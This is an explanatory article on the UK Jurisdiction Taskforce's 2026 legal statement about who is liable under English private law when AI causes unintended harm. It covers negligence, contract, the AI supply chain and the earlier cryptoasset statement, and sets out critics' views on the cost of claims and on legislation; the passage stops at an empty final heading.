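# The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms

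## What the statement is and how English law assigns liability for harm

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on who is liable when artificial intelligence (AI) causes unintended harm. The taskforce concluded that the existing law of England and Wales can provide redress for it without a new liability regime. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses that build and use AI, and the law of negligence to govern most of the rest.

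A legal statement is a published opinion on what the law already is, and it does not bind any court. This one, *Liability for AI Harms under the private law of England and Wales*, runs to 130 pages by the Law Gazette's count. The taskforce warns that it is not legal advice, as the law firm Mills & Reeve tells its clients. Lawyers still expect it to carry weight because English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out. There is also very little other guidance, since no English court had yet applied the law of negligence to a failure of AI, as far as the drafters could tell.

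### The taskforce and its authors

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is part of LawtechUK, a programme that promotes legal technology. The Ministry of Justice funds LawtechUK through a grant, and two organisations, CodeBase and Legal Geek, run it. The taskforce describes itself as industry-led and independent, so its statement is not government policy despite the ministry's support. Its members include judges, barristers, a Law Commissioner and the UK head of fintech at the law firm Linklaters, and it has an observer from the Financial Conduct Authority. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the taskforce throughout the AI project as Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales.

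The taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law for technology as well as to explain that law. According to its home page, one aim of a legal statement is to demonstrate that the common law can respond "consistently and flexibly" to new commercial mechanisms. That aim is relevant to judging the taskforce's finding here that the common law copes well.

Matthew Lavy KC, a barrister at 4 Pump Court who once worked as a software developer, led the drafting. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the other five drafters as Iain Munro, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. The drafters consulted eight experts, including the law professors Ryan Abbott, Sarah Green and Peter Wills. Two others, Lawrence Akka KC and David Quest KC, had written the taskforce's first legal statement with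 Lavy in 2019.

The best evidence is that the taskforce began in 2018, the year before that statement. Vos (2025), its chair, gave this date in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, and said that the LawtechUK Panel, which set up the taskforce, began in the same year. A government news story of 2023, *New members to bring additional expertise to LawtechUK*, also puts the start of the panel in July 2018. The taskforce's home page, the Law Gazette and 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, a notice from Munden's chambers, all give 2020 as the year of its foundation, but this must be too late. Regulation Tomorrow's *UKJT consultation on issues underlying cryptoassets, DLT and smart contracts* (2019) records a consultation that the taskforce opened on 9 May 2019. Tech Nation's press release *UK takes significant step towards legal certainty for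 blockchain technology and cryptocurrencies* (2019) announced the finished statement that November and named Vos as chair.

### From subcommittee to final text

The taskforce's three earlier legal statements all concerned digital assets: cryptoassets and smart contracts in 2019, digital securities in 2023, and the treatment of digital assets in insolvency in 2024. The UKJT set up a subcommittee on AI in December 2024, according to Tom Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Whittaker heads AI advice at the law firm Burges Salmon and sat in the expert group. Vos mentioned the plan in public on 5 February 2025. The questions he listed that day, in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI Event*, already included whether a professional could be liable for failing to use AI.

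Vos announced the work more fully on 12 March 2025 and gave three reasons for it. The European Union and the United States had similar projects under way. People in Britain were calling for new AI liabilities, and the government needed a reliable account of the present law to judge those calls. Businesses also did not know when developers or users of AI might be liable, which Vos thought was perhaps the strongest reason.

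Vos's reference to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was already out of date, because the European Commission had announced a month earlier, on 11 February, that it would withdraw the proposal. He acknowledged the withdrawal in a lecture in Sydney the following year.

Vos also said in March 2025 that the taskforce would consider whether Parliament needed to step in. By the launch, the drafters had backed away from that question. "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be," Lavy told the Law Gazette. But Lavy also said in the launch announcement that remedies for AI harms do not require a new liability regime, which comes close to expressing such an opinion.

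The later dates are simple:

- **14 January 2026:** the taskforce published a draft and opened a public consultation.
- **27 January:** it held an online consultation event, to which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had invited industry experts.
- **13 February:** the consultation closed.
- **7 July:** the taskforce launched the final statement at the Law Society in London.

The final version replaces the draft. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) compares the two texts and shows that the main conclusions are the same, though the drafters added material on several points and rewrote the analysis of defamation.

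### What the statement covers

The statement's title limits it to the private law of England and Wales. Private law covers claims by one person or company against another, usually for money, but not prosecutions or regulators' fines. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legal systems, so the statement does not cover the whole UK, despite the taskforce's name.

The statement also covers only the liability of people who did not intend harm. It therefore does not deal with the liability of a criminal who uses AI as a weapon, although it does discuss whether the AI's developer could be liable for what the criminal did with it.

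Within those limits, the taskforce set out to answer three questions, which Vos (2026) stated plainly in the Sydney lecture *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. When are the developers of large language models, and others in the AI supply chain, liable for harm that AI causes? When are the professionals, businesses and individuals who use the models liable? And when are professionals liable for not using AI to protect a client or patient?

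Whittaker lists what the drafters left out:

- the economic torts, which are wrongs such as inducing someone to break a contract
- competition claims
- intellectual property
- data protection
- issues arising from the use of AI by public authorities
- legal issues about how AI forms contracts

Some of these omissions are large. The statement does not address an illustrator's objection that a company trained a model on her drawings, or a patient's complaint under data protection law that a chatbot leaked their records. The exclusion for public authorities must be narrower than it sounds, however, because the statement discusses an NHS trust whose diagnostic tool injures a patient. The exclusion presumably covers the special rules on challenging official decisions, but not the ordinary duties that a public hospital shares with a private one.

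### What counts as AI

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", a phrase it chose to avoid tying the law to any one technique. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the drafters treat autonomy as the feature that matters legally, rather than machine learning or language models as such. The definition covers self-driving cars as well as generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), although 5RB's notice describes the statement as being about generative AI.

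The legal statement uses "autonomous" to refer to three difficulties: the system's outputs cannot be reliably predicted from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and the user has only limited control over what it produces.

An accountant who gets a wrong total from a spreadsheet can find the faulty formula, see why it gave the wrong figure and correct it. The same figures will then give the same total every time. A chatbot given the same task may produce different answers on different attempts, and its explanation of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer. The accountant can reword the request but cannot dictate the result.

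A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the definition "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". It covers systems with very different degrees of autonomy, from one that suggests a word to an agent that runs a week-long project with hardly any supervision, although the agent raises much greater legal difficulties. The taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at the higher levels of autonomy unless the law of tort develops further.

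An AI system cannot be a defendant, however autonomous it is, because English law does not give it legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity, which companies have, to own property, owe duties and be sued. Every claim for harm from AI must therefore be made against a person or organisation, and the statement is meant to establish which one. Lavy thinks there will usually be a possible defendant: "In the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

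### Contract and tort

In the taskforce's analysis, liability for non-deliberate harm comes from responsibilities that people take on voluntarily, mostly by contract, or that the law imposes whether or not they agreed, mostly through tort. Torts are civil wrongs that give a right to compensation, even between strangers.

The taskforce expects businesses in the AI industry to divide risk among themselves mainly by contract. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can ask the seller to promise a certain accuracy (a warranty) or to cover the hospital's losses if patients sue (an indemnity). The seller can try to cap what it might have to pay (a limitation) or to rule out liability altogether (an exclusion). The courts enforce what the parties agreed, subject to the usual controls on unfair terms, and all of this applies to AI as it does to other products.

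But a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The patient whose tumour the software missed has no contract with the company that wrote it, so she has to claim in tort, in most cases for negligence.

### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing foreseeable loss by failing to take the care the law requires. The claimant, the person who sues, has to establish four things against the defendant. Suppose a roofer working above a busy pavement drops a slate, and it breaks a passer-by's arm.

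1. **Duty of care.** The defendant must have owed the claimant a legal obligation to take reasonable care. The roofer plainly owes one to people walking underneath.
2. **Breach.** The defendant must have fallen below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. If a reasonable roofer would have put up a safety net and this one did not, there is a breach.
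3. **Causation.** The breach must have caused the loss. The ordinary test is the but-for test: would the loss have happened without the breach? If the slate would have torn through any net, the claim fails, however careless the roofer was.
4. **Foreseeability.** The loss must be of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen. A broken arm is just what anyone would expect from a falling slate. A freak chain of events that ends in a warehouse fire three streets away is not.

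Under the second element, the court compares a professional's conduct with what a reasonable body of members of the same profession would have done, and that standard shifts as practice changes.

The autonomy of AI can make foreseeability, causation and breach harder to establish. If nobody could predict what a system would do, the defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If nobody can reconstruct why the system did it, the claimant will struggle to show what would have happened without the breach. A user with little control over the output can argue that even a careful person would not have prevented the error, so there was no breach.

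The claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. Missing evidence therefore usually hurts the claimant. The result is normally all or nothing. If a passer-by shows a 51 per cent chance that a net would have stopped the slate, she recovers her whole loss, but at 49 per cent she recovers none of it.

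The EU's abandoned directive would have shifted some of that burden to defendants. As Vos described the plan in March 2025, a claimant would have had to show damage and a reasonable likelihood that the defendant's negligence had influenced the AI's output. The court would then have presumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. English law has no general presumption of this kind.

Some rules adjust who pays, or how much. Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. A non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, stays with the person who owes it even when someone else does the work. If the claimant was partly to blame, the court can reduce the damages for contributory negligence. But where nobody was at fault and no contract covers the loss, the injured person bears it; in the statement's words,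 "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The main exception is strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not depend on carelessness.

### How judges extend the law

Parliament has passed no general statute on liability for AI, so an English judge hearing an AI case will work mainly from earlier judgments. Judges made most of the law of negligence this way, one case at a time. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it on the same point. When no court has decided the point, the lawyers on each side look for the most similar decided case and argue about whether its reasoning applies. The judge then decides whether to extend the rule slightly to cover the new case.

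The taskforce reasons by the same method, which leaves room for argument. One of its examples is *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), a claim about cryptocurrency that thieves had allegedly taken. The Court of Appeal held it at least arguable that the developers of the underlying software owed duties to the currency's owners, because the developers controlled the software by correcting its faults. The taskforce reasons by analogy that an AI developer who has sent out updates to reduce a risk of harm may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care.

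A&O Shearman's lawyers find the idea surprising but accept that the case supports it. The support is fairly thin, because "arguable" means only that the claim was good enough to go to trial. The duties in question were also fiduciary, meaning duties of loyalty rather than duties to take care. A judge could follow the taskforce's analogy or reject it without departing from precedent.

### The AI supply chain

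The roofer's case has one obvious defendant, but a commercial AI product usually involves several companies. The taskforce sorts them into six roles, using a framework from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data. One of the taskforce's own examples is a radiologist who reads medical scans with the help of AI, and the last column below lists who else might be involved with such a tool.

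| Role | What they do | In the radiology example |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Supplies material for training a model | An archive that licenses old scans |
| Foundation model developer | Builds a general-purpose model on which others build products | A laboratory whose model can interpret many kinds of image |
| Application developer | Turns the model into a product for a particular use | The firm that sells the scan-reading tool |
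| Hosting supplier | Runs the software on its own computers | A cloud company |
| User | Puts the system to work | The hospital and the radiologist |
| Affected third party | Feels the effects of the system without having chosen it | The patient |

"User" here covers both a person typing questions into a chatbot at home and a business or public body that builds AI into its services. "Deployer" is the clearer term for the business or public body, and the difference matters because a deployer often exposes other people to the system. The roles can also overlap. For example, a company that trains a foundation model and sells its own chatbot is both a foundation model developer and an application developer.

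Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) stresses that none of these parties can see the whole chain. The laboratory may not know that a hospital is using its model to look for tumours, and the hospital may know little about the scans in the training data. Each business typically contracts with the next one in the chain, so the hospital can claim against the firm that sold it the tool, and that firm may have a claim against the laboratory, depending on the terms each negotiated. The patient is not a party to those contracts. If she sues the hospital and wins, the hospital can ask the court to make the tool's developer contribute to her compensation under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, provided that the developer is also liable to her for the same damage.

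## The taskforce's view that existing law is enough

The taskforce's case for relying on existing law has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system has no legal personality, so only a person or an organisation can be liable for the harm it causes.
2. Contract and negligence already provide the rules for deciding which person or organisation that is.
3. Legal questions that are truly new are rare, even where the technology is new.
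4. When a new question does come up, courts can answer it by extending precedent, as they have for earlier technologies.
5. A special liability regime for AI is therefore unnecessary.

### The support for each premise

AI has no legal personality, so software cannot be a defendant and a business cannot escape a claim by blaming it. The court will ask who chose the system, who tested it and who was supposed to check its output. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the cause of harm in most real examples is "the use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it". In Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, David McIlwaine similarly reads the statement as rejecting the idea that AI has created a legal vacuum.

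But the rule that the machine cannot pay does not mean that someone else must. If everyone involved took reasonable care, an injured stranger generally bears the loss. Lavy acknowledged that the consultation had drawn questions about this gap.

Eight months before the final statement came out, Vos (2025) said in *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce* that contract was an "obviously adequate framework" for dividing risk between businesses, and that the project would concentrate on harm to third parties. The argument that existing law is enough therefore depends mostly on negligence. Negligence is suitable in one respect, because its central test isn't tied to any particular technology, and a judge can ask what a reasonable person would have done with a scalpel, a spreadsheet or a chatbot.

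The taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI failures, as quoted in Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*. It was more guarded about practice, where it saw no difficulty "in many cases". This implies difficulty in some cases, presumably including those where nobody can reconstruct why a system did what it did.

SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the January draft, in which the taskforce claimed that true novelty is rare. The taskforce distinguished new legal questions from new facts to which a court can apply an old rule fairly easily, and thought that many AI harms involve only new facts. Mishcon de Reya reports an example from the final version, in which a driver asks an AI to plan a route and follows it despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. If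 the driver is harmed and sues, the court will probably reduce the damages because the driver was partly to blame, and it can do so without an earlier case about AI route planners.

Even if open legal questions are rare, a single one may affect thousands of claims. For example, Enyo Law notes that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person, a question that matters to every company with a customer-service chatbot.

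The taskforce cites history as evidence that the courts can answer such questions. It writes that English law "has frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technological developments" and that negligence has "an ability to adapt, incrementally". Lavy's example was mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill, so they would have recovered nothing under the ordinary test of causation. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that in *Fairchild* (2002) the House of Lords held that they need only show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

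*Fairchild* is good evidence that judges will relax a rule that would defeat a deserving claim. However, the workers had lost in the Court of Appeal, which applied the law as it then stood. The taskforce's conclusion that existing law can provide redress therefore relies partly on rules that judges have not yet made, as the taskforce accepts in the case of highly autonomous systems.

Judges also have much less freedom with a statute than with their own precedents, and cannot extend an Act by analogy in the way that they extended the rule on causation in *Fairchild*. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA 1987) covers defective goods, and the taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count as goods. Whittaker, who sat in the taskforce's expert group, accepts that this gap may need legislation.

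The drafters kept their conclusion after the consultation, and they seem to have answered the questions about gaps mainly by pointing to more existing law. They added sections on non-delegable duties, contributory negligence and "material contribution", a looser test of causation for harm to which several wrongdoers contributed. They said more about professionals' duty to investigate AI tools and check the output. They also replaced their account of who publishes a defamatory statement that an AI generates. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech, old law* that the drafters now say it is unclear how two statutory defences apply to such statements.

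### Certainty and the market for English law

Vos also makes an economic argument. "Where there is clarity, private law systems will be chosen," Vos (2026) told an audience in Sydney in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*. Companies can usually choose which law governs their contracts, and many with no connection to England choose English law. In March 2025 Vos said that insurance, transport, finance and banking contracts under English law were worth trillions of dollars, and that legal services had contributed £37 billion to the UK economy in the previous year. Legal IT Insider reports a suggestion that the AI statement could likewise make England and Wales more attractive for AI contracts and disputes.

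Andrew Griffith, then a Treasury minister, made a similar claim in the Law Commission's *New recommendations for reform and development of the law on digital assets*, saying that Britain's "flexible common law attracts business across the world". Vos also expects clear rules to encourage people in Britain to use AI. In November 2025 he said that worry about liability was thought to be discouraging professional firms from adopting some tools.

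None of these speakers offers evidence that a legal statement has changed anyone's choice of law, though such an effect would be hard to measure. The argument also fits contract better than tort, because two companies negotiating a software licence can compare legal systems and choose one. When an autonomous machine hits a pedestrian, neither she nor the company she sues can usually choose the law that governs her claim.

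Vos has a stronger point when he compares English law with the alternatives, because a special regime would have borderline cases of its own and passing a statute would not guarantee certainty. The EU has extended its strict liability rules for products to software. In Sydney, Vos described the European Law Institute's account of how those rules might cover an online service: the service may itself be software, it may depend on defective software running in the background, or it may be a component of something that is clearly a product, such as an app. He expects this to produce "legal difficulty and even confusion". American courts disagree about whether constitutional free speech protection shields AI companies from claims.

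It is odd, though, that the taskforce relies on flexible law to provide certainty. Judges can still adjust how a flexible rule applies to new facts, which helps a claimant with an unusual case but makes it harder for a business to know its exposure in advance. A new statute usually applies only to later events, whereas a judge's extension of a precedent applies to the past conduct of the parties in court. On proving cause, Lavy conceded that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases".

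### What the taskforce does not claim

Wiggin's *AI and Legal Liability*, which discusses the January draft, reports that the taskforce does not see its role as proposing reforms on policy grounds. The taskforce's conclusion that existing law *can* provide redress is therefore modest. It means that an injured person has legal routes to compensation. The taskforce did not try to establish how many injured people would succeed by those routes, how long it would take them or whether different rules would serve them better.

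A reformer can accept every legal proposition in the statement and still want a new statute. If only one in ten people with a good claim against an AI developer could afford to bring it, and each of them won after five years, existing law could still provide redress, but it would be very hard to argue that it provided the best redress. Critics object that the existing routes will often be useless in practice.

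The conclusion that a special regime is "unnecessary" means only that some remedy would be available in most cases without one, and such a regime might still be desirable.

People who use the statement do not always keep to this. Whittaker writes that it shows confidence in the common law "without the need for hasty or prescriptive legislation", which is a view about what Parliament should do. The taskforce's early plans encouraged that reading, since as late as November 2025 Vos said it would consider where legislation might be needed. In March he had also said that the sector needed reassurance that people harmed by AI could be compensated under English law. That was not a neutral starting point, and Vos, as chair, evidently expected the answer the statement gave. This does not make the legal analysis wrong, and six barristers put their names to it.

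### The record of the earlier statements

The taskforce has promised certainty before, and its statement on cryptoassets has been around long enough to show how such a promise turns out.

In May 2019 Vos did not think it obvious that English law would treat cryptoassets as property. If it did not, he wanted lawmakers to consider "a quick and simple legislative approach". The obstacle was *Colonial Bank v Whinney*, an 1885 case that lawyers had taken to mean that personal property comes in only two kinds: physical objects, called things in possession, and rights that the holder can enforce by suing, such as a debt, called things in action. A bitcoin is not a physical object, and its holder has nobody to sue. On that reading a bitcoin was not property, and a victim of theft could not have claimed it back as its owner.

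The taskforce concluded in November 2019 that cryptoassets could be property, and a judge relied on its reasoning within weeks. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) is the official summary of the case. A hacker had encrypted a company's computers and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The company's insurer paid US$950,000 as 109.25 bitcoins, then traced 96 of them to an address at the exchange Bitfinex. It asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, an order that stops others from dealing with property that the applicant claims as its own, so the court had to decide whether bitcoins were property.

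Mr Justice Bryan decided on 13 December 2019 that bitcoins were property. They met the established criteria because they were definable, third parties could identify them and take them over, and they had some permanence. He also held that the judges in *Colonial Bank* had not meant to exclude from property everything that was neither a physical object nor an enforceable right. English courts had since treated milk quotas and carbon emissions allowances as property. On this point he adopted the taskforce's reasoning, and Simmons & Simmons' *Cryptoassets are property* reports that he found its analysis "compelling".

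That was a real success for a document with no legal force, but the circumstances made it easier. CMS's *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property* points out that the judge was deciding an interim application without arguments from the other side. Judges in two earlier cases, in 2018 and 2019, had also assumed that cryptocurrency was property without giving full reasons, so the taskforce supplied reasons for a result the courts were already moving towards.

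Most of the published judgments on crypto fraud came from interim hearings, according to Holmes and Valkov in *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges*. The first High Court ruling after a full trial that a cryptocurrency can be property came only in 2024, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, according to SCL's *High Court considers cryptocurrency status in English law* (2024). Mr D'Aloia said he had lost money to a scam, and he sued an exchange, among others, to recover it. The court agreed with him about property but rejected his claim because his expert evidence did not prove the claim.

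By then the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended legislation. Its consultation drew on the taskforce's conclusions. Legal Futures' *Law Commission wants digital assets to be “third category of thing”* reports that some respondents, including senior judges, wanted a statute to state what they took to be the existing common law. Parliament passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force on 2 December 2025 (Mishcon de Reya, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*). Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action.

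The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that a statute was useful even though the cases already supported the same position, because no upper court had given a definitive ruling and there was "lingering uncertainty". Parliament removed that doubt but did little else. Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) stresses that the Act does not confirm that any particular kind of asset is property, and the courts still have to work out the limits of the new category. According to Hogan Lovells' *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 comes into force*, the Ministry of Justice has asked the taskforce for guidance on what it means to control a digital asset.

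The taskforce was right about the law in 2019, and Parliament confirmed its answer, but full certainty took another six years and a statute. In November 2025, Vos described the 2019 statement more modestly than people usually describe legal statements, saying it gave the market certainty while the Law Commission prepared its report. If the AI statement works as well, businesses will have a reliable guide for some years and may then get legislation.

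The later statements, on digital securities (2023) and insolvency (2024), have had less visible influence. Whittaker writes that courts have widely cited both the 2019 and 2023 statements, but he names no case. When Vos discussed all three in November 2025, he described only the 2019 statement as widely cited by courts. He suggested that an international version of the taskforce, which began work in July 2025 with experts from six countries, could examine how far all three statements hold abroad.

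### Cryptoassets and negligence compared

Whether bitcoin is property is a single question of law, and a court's answer for one bitcoin applies to all of them, whoever owns them and however they were lost. Good barristers can settle most of the argument in writing.

Negligence is different because a finding that one radiologist was careless to rely on a scan-reading tool does little to settle whether another radiologist, with a newer tool and more patients, was careless too. The taskforce repeatedly says that the outcome of AI claims depends on the facts, which no legal statement can supply. In *D'Aloia*, the claimant won on the point that the 2019 statement had addressed but still lost his case on the evidence. That is likely to be the more common experience for people who sue over AI.

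The AI statement will also meet more resistance than the taskforce's statement on cryptoassets did. Nobody appeared before Mr Justice Bryan to argue that bitcoins were not property, and the crypto industry had good reason to want them treated as property. An AI developer facing a large claim will have lawyers, and probably insurers, with a strong interest in disputing any point in the statement that favours the claimant.

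The comparison still has some value, because some of the questions in the AI statement are also pure questions of law. One is whether a hospital's non-delegable duty makes it liable for a defect in a supplier's software. Another is whether the looser "material contribution" test can apply to harm from AI. A judge could adopt the taskforce's answer to either question, as Mr Justice Bryan adopted its answer on bitcoin, and later claimants would benefit whatever the facts of their own cases. The 2019 record is decent evidence that the statement will be influential on points like these, though it gives little reason to expect that the statement will let a business or an injured person predict who would win a particular claim.

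There was no sign that a court had used the statement in its first six weeks. The law firms' commentaries from July and August 2026 mention no judgment that cites it, and neither does Vos's Sydney lecture of 18 August. On 13 August Mishcon de Reya predicted that judges would find the statement persuasive, but wrote that it remained to be seen how English law would react once such claims reached the courts. The lack of known citations is weak evidence either way, because a contested negligence claim can easily take years to reach judgment. *AA* came so soon after the 2019 statement because the insurer needed an urgent order before the bitcoins disappeared.

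## The view that existing law leaves injured people without redress

Most critics accept the taskforce's account of the rules but doubt that injured people could make much use of them. Personal injury lawyers warn that AI claims will be too risky and expensive to bring. Two parliamentary committees want new legislation, and the Law Commission has asked whether there might be some harms for which nobody is liable.

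Only the injury lawyers examined the taskforce's text in detail, and they were responding to the January draft. The Law Society commented briefly on the project while it waited for the final version. The committees and the Law Commission examined the law in general. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, the human rights committee held its last evidence session on 25 February 2026. That was more than four months before the taskforce finished. The Law Commission published its paper in 2025, before the draft came out.

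### The cost and risk of a claim

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) made the most detailed practical criticism in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its February response to the taskforce. APIL speaks for lawyers who represent injured people, so its members would gain from rules that made claims easier to win, but they also know which cases a firm will take on. APIL welcomed the draft but objected that nobody can tell how courts will handle proof of causation when an AI system is opaque. It wrote that a firm that accepts such a case "is likely to be taking a very large risk", so claimants will struggle to find a lawyer.

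The way injury claims are funded supports this. Legal aid does not cover most of them, so claimants usually rely on "no win, no fee" agreements, under which the firm is not paid if the claim fails. If the claim succeeds, the defendant pays most of the firm's costs. The firm may also take a success fee out of the damages. The law generally caps this fee at 25 per cent of the compensation for the injury itself and for past losses.

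Suppose an AI claim costs the firm £60,000 to run, including experts, and is worth £80,000, none of it for future losses. If the firm wins, it recovers its costs and earns at most £20,000, but if it loses, it is £60,000 out of pocket. It therefore has to win three in four such cases to break even, assuming losing defendants repay its costs in full. A sensible firm would turn away a claimant with a 60 per cent chance of winning, even though that is a good case by ordinary standards.

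The firm also has to make this decision before it sees much evidence. APIL imagines a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner still has the fridge but probably cannot access the software, and APIL thinks this problem will be worst before a claim has started. Courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents at that stage, but the person who asks for the order normally pays the other side's costs of dealing with the request. An expert may also need to run the software to find the fault, which cannot be done from documents.

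Trade secrets are probably a smaller obstacle than developers suggest. Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 not to be "hoodwinked" by claims of commercial confidentiality, because business courts deal with such issues in side hearings all the time (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct the transcript.

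### Defendants abroad and group claims

APIL also worries that the company at fault will often be in another country. It fears that if the fridge's manufacturer shows that an AI chip caused the fire, the owner will have to pursue the chip's maker, which is probably overseas. This example is fairly weak, because the maker of a finished product is generally strictly liable under the CPA 1987 even when the defect lies in a component. The owner can sue the manufacturer and leave it to pursue its supplier.

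The problem is more serious when the software arrives separately. A householder who downloads an update directly from a foreign developer may have no British importer to sue, and APIL asks whether the householder could count as the importer. Where there is an importer, it may lack suitable insurance.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says most of the leading models are made by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". That phrase is too strong for private claims, since an English court can hear a case against a foreign company over an injury in England. But the claimant normally needs the court's permission to serve the claim abroad, and if she wins, she may have to ask a foreign court to make the company pay. Both steps add to the £60,000.

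Group claims could make such cases affordable. If fifty people are harmed by the same fault, a £60,000 investigation costs each of them £1,200. APIL asked the taskforce whether AI cases fit the existing court rules on group litigation. In summarising the final statement, Whittaker mentions no guidance on this question, on foreign defendants or on early access to software.

The answer will probably depend on what the claimants have in common. If fifty patients allege the same defect in a scan-reading tool, their claims raise the same technical question, which is expensive to resolve, and a court could decide it once for all of them. If each patient instead alleges that her own hospital failed to check the result, the court has to examine fifty sets of facts, and hearing the claims together saves much less money.

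APIL also asked for specially trained judges, and wanted the taskforce to consider people who sue without a lawyer because an AI tool has wrongly persuaded them that they have a claim. These people may have to pay the other side's costs when they lose. People whom law firms have turned away are presumably among the most likely to rely on such tools, so the shortage of lawyers could make this problem worse. APIL also objected to the draft's treatment of causation, radiologists who do not use AI, and defective products.

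### What the Law Society wants

The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, has made a similar complaint in milder terms. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said in March 2026: "It needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". He was welcoming the taskforce's project, and he also wanted clearer guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI (Cross, 2026, *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*).

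It isn't clear whether Jeffery wanted the law changed or better explained. A legal statement can explain how a claimant proves cause, but only a court or Parliament can make it easier to prove. Three months earlier, the Law Society's Janis Wong had told the human rights committee that too little regulation would leave people unprotected and too much could hold back innovation, but she did not go as far as calling for an AI liability statute.

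### The taskforce's answer on practical obstacles

The taskforce can fairly reply that legal funding and court procedure are not part of the law of liability, and that they make other complicated claims difficult too. A patient who blames a new medicine for an injury, for example, also needs expensive experts and may have to sue a foreign manufacturer.

Claimants can also often sue a local defendant instead of an overseas developer. Whittaker writes that an NHS trust with a non-delegable duty to its patients cannot escape liability by blaming a third-party developer for a defect in an AI tool. A patient may then not need to identify the developer or sue it in California. The trust can pursue the developer, and it has the money and lawyers to do so.

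This is a good answer for patients, but it does less for a pedestrian or someone who uses a chatbot at home, because non-delegable duties arise only in certain relationships, such as those between hospital and patient or employer and employee. The final statement gives a patient more legal arguments than the draft did, but she must generally still prove that somebody was careless, and she may have to pay an expert for the technical evidence.

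### The parliamentary committees

The case for legislation draws on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. The committee, whose twelve members come from both Houses of Parliament, found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates their work, and the committee concluded that this would leave some people without redress.

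Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a law reform charity, told the committee that people cannot complain about an AI system if they do not know it was used. She also said that police use of facial recognition had led to only one court case because of the time and cost of suing.

The committee's other main complaint was that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems. It said that deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. Hooper had argued much the same in December, adding that American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If insurers exclude these liabilities, a deployer could accept liability in a contract and then be unable to pay. Hooper pointed out that taxpayers would pay if the deployer were a public body.

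Alex Sobel, who chaired the committee by the time it reported, told Hooper at the same hearing that he personally thought the legal framework was "wholly insufficient". Sobel had a firm opinion before the inquiry ended, as Vos did before the taskforce finished its work.

The committee and the taskforce disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly considered different harms. The committee's examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, face scanning in public places and software that flags workers for discipline. Most of these fall wholly or partly outside the taskforce's statement, which excludes deliberate harm, data protection and public authorities' use of AI. English law could therefore deal adequately with a careless radiologist but still leave a prisoner without redress when an algorithm wrongly classes him as dangerous.

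Where the two overlap, the taskforce has a partial answer. A patient is not a party to the hospital's contract with the developer, so the contract's terms cannot by themselves stop her from suing either of them. But being able to sue is of little use to her if the hospital has no money and the developer owed her no duty.

### What new legislation would add

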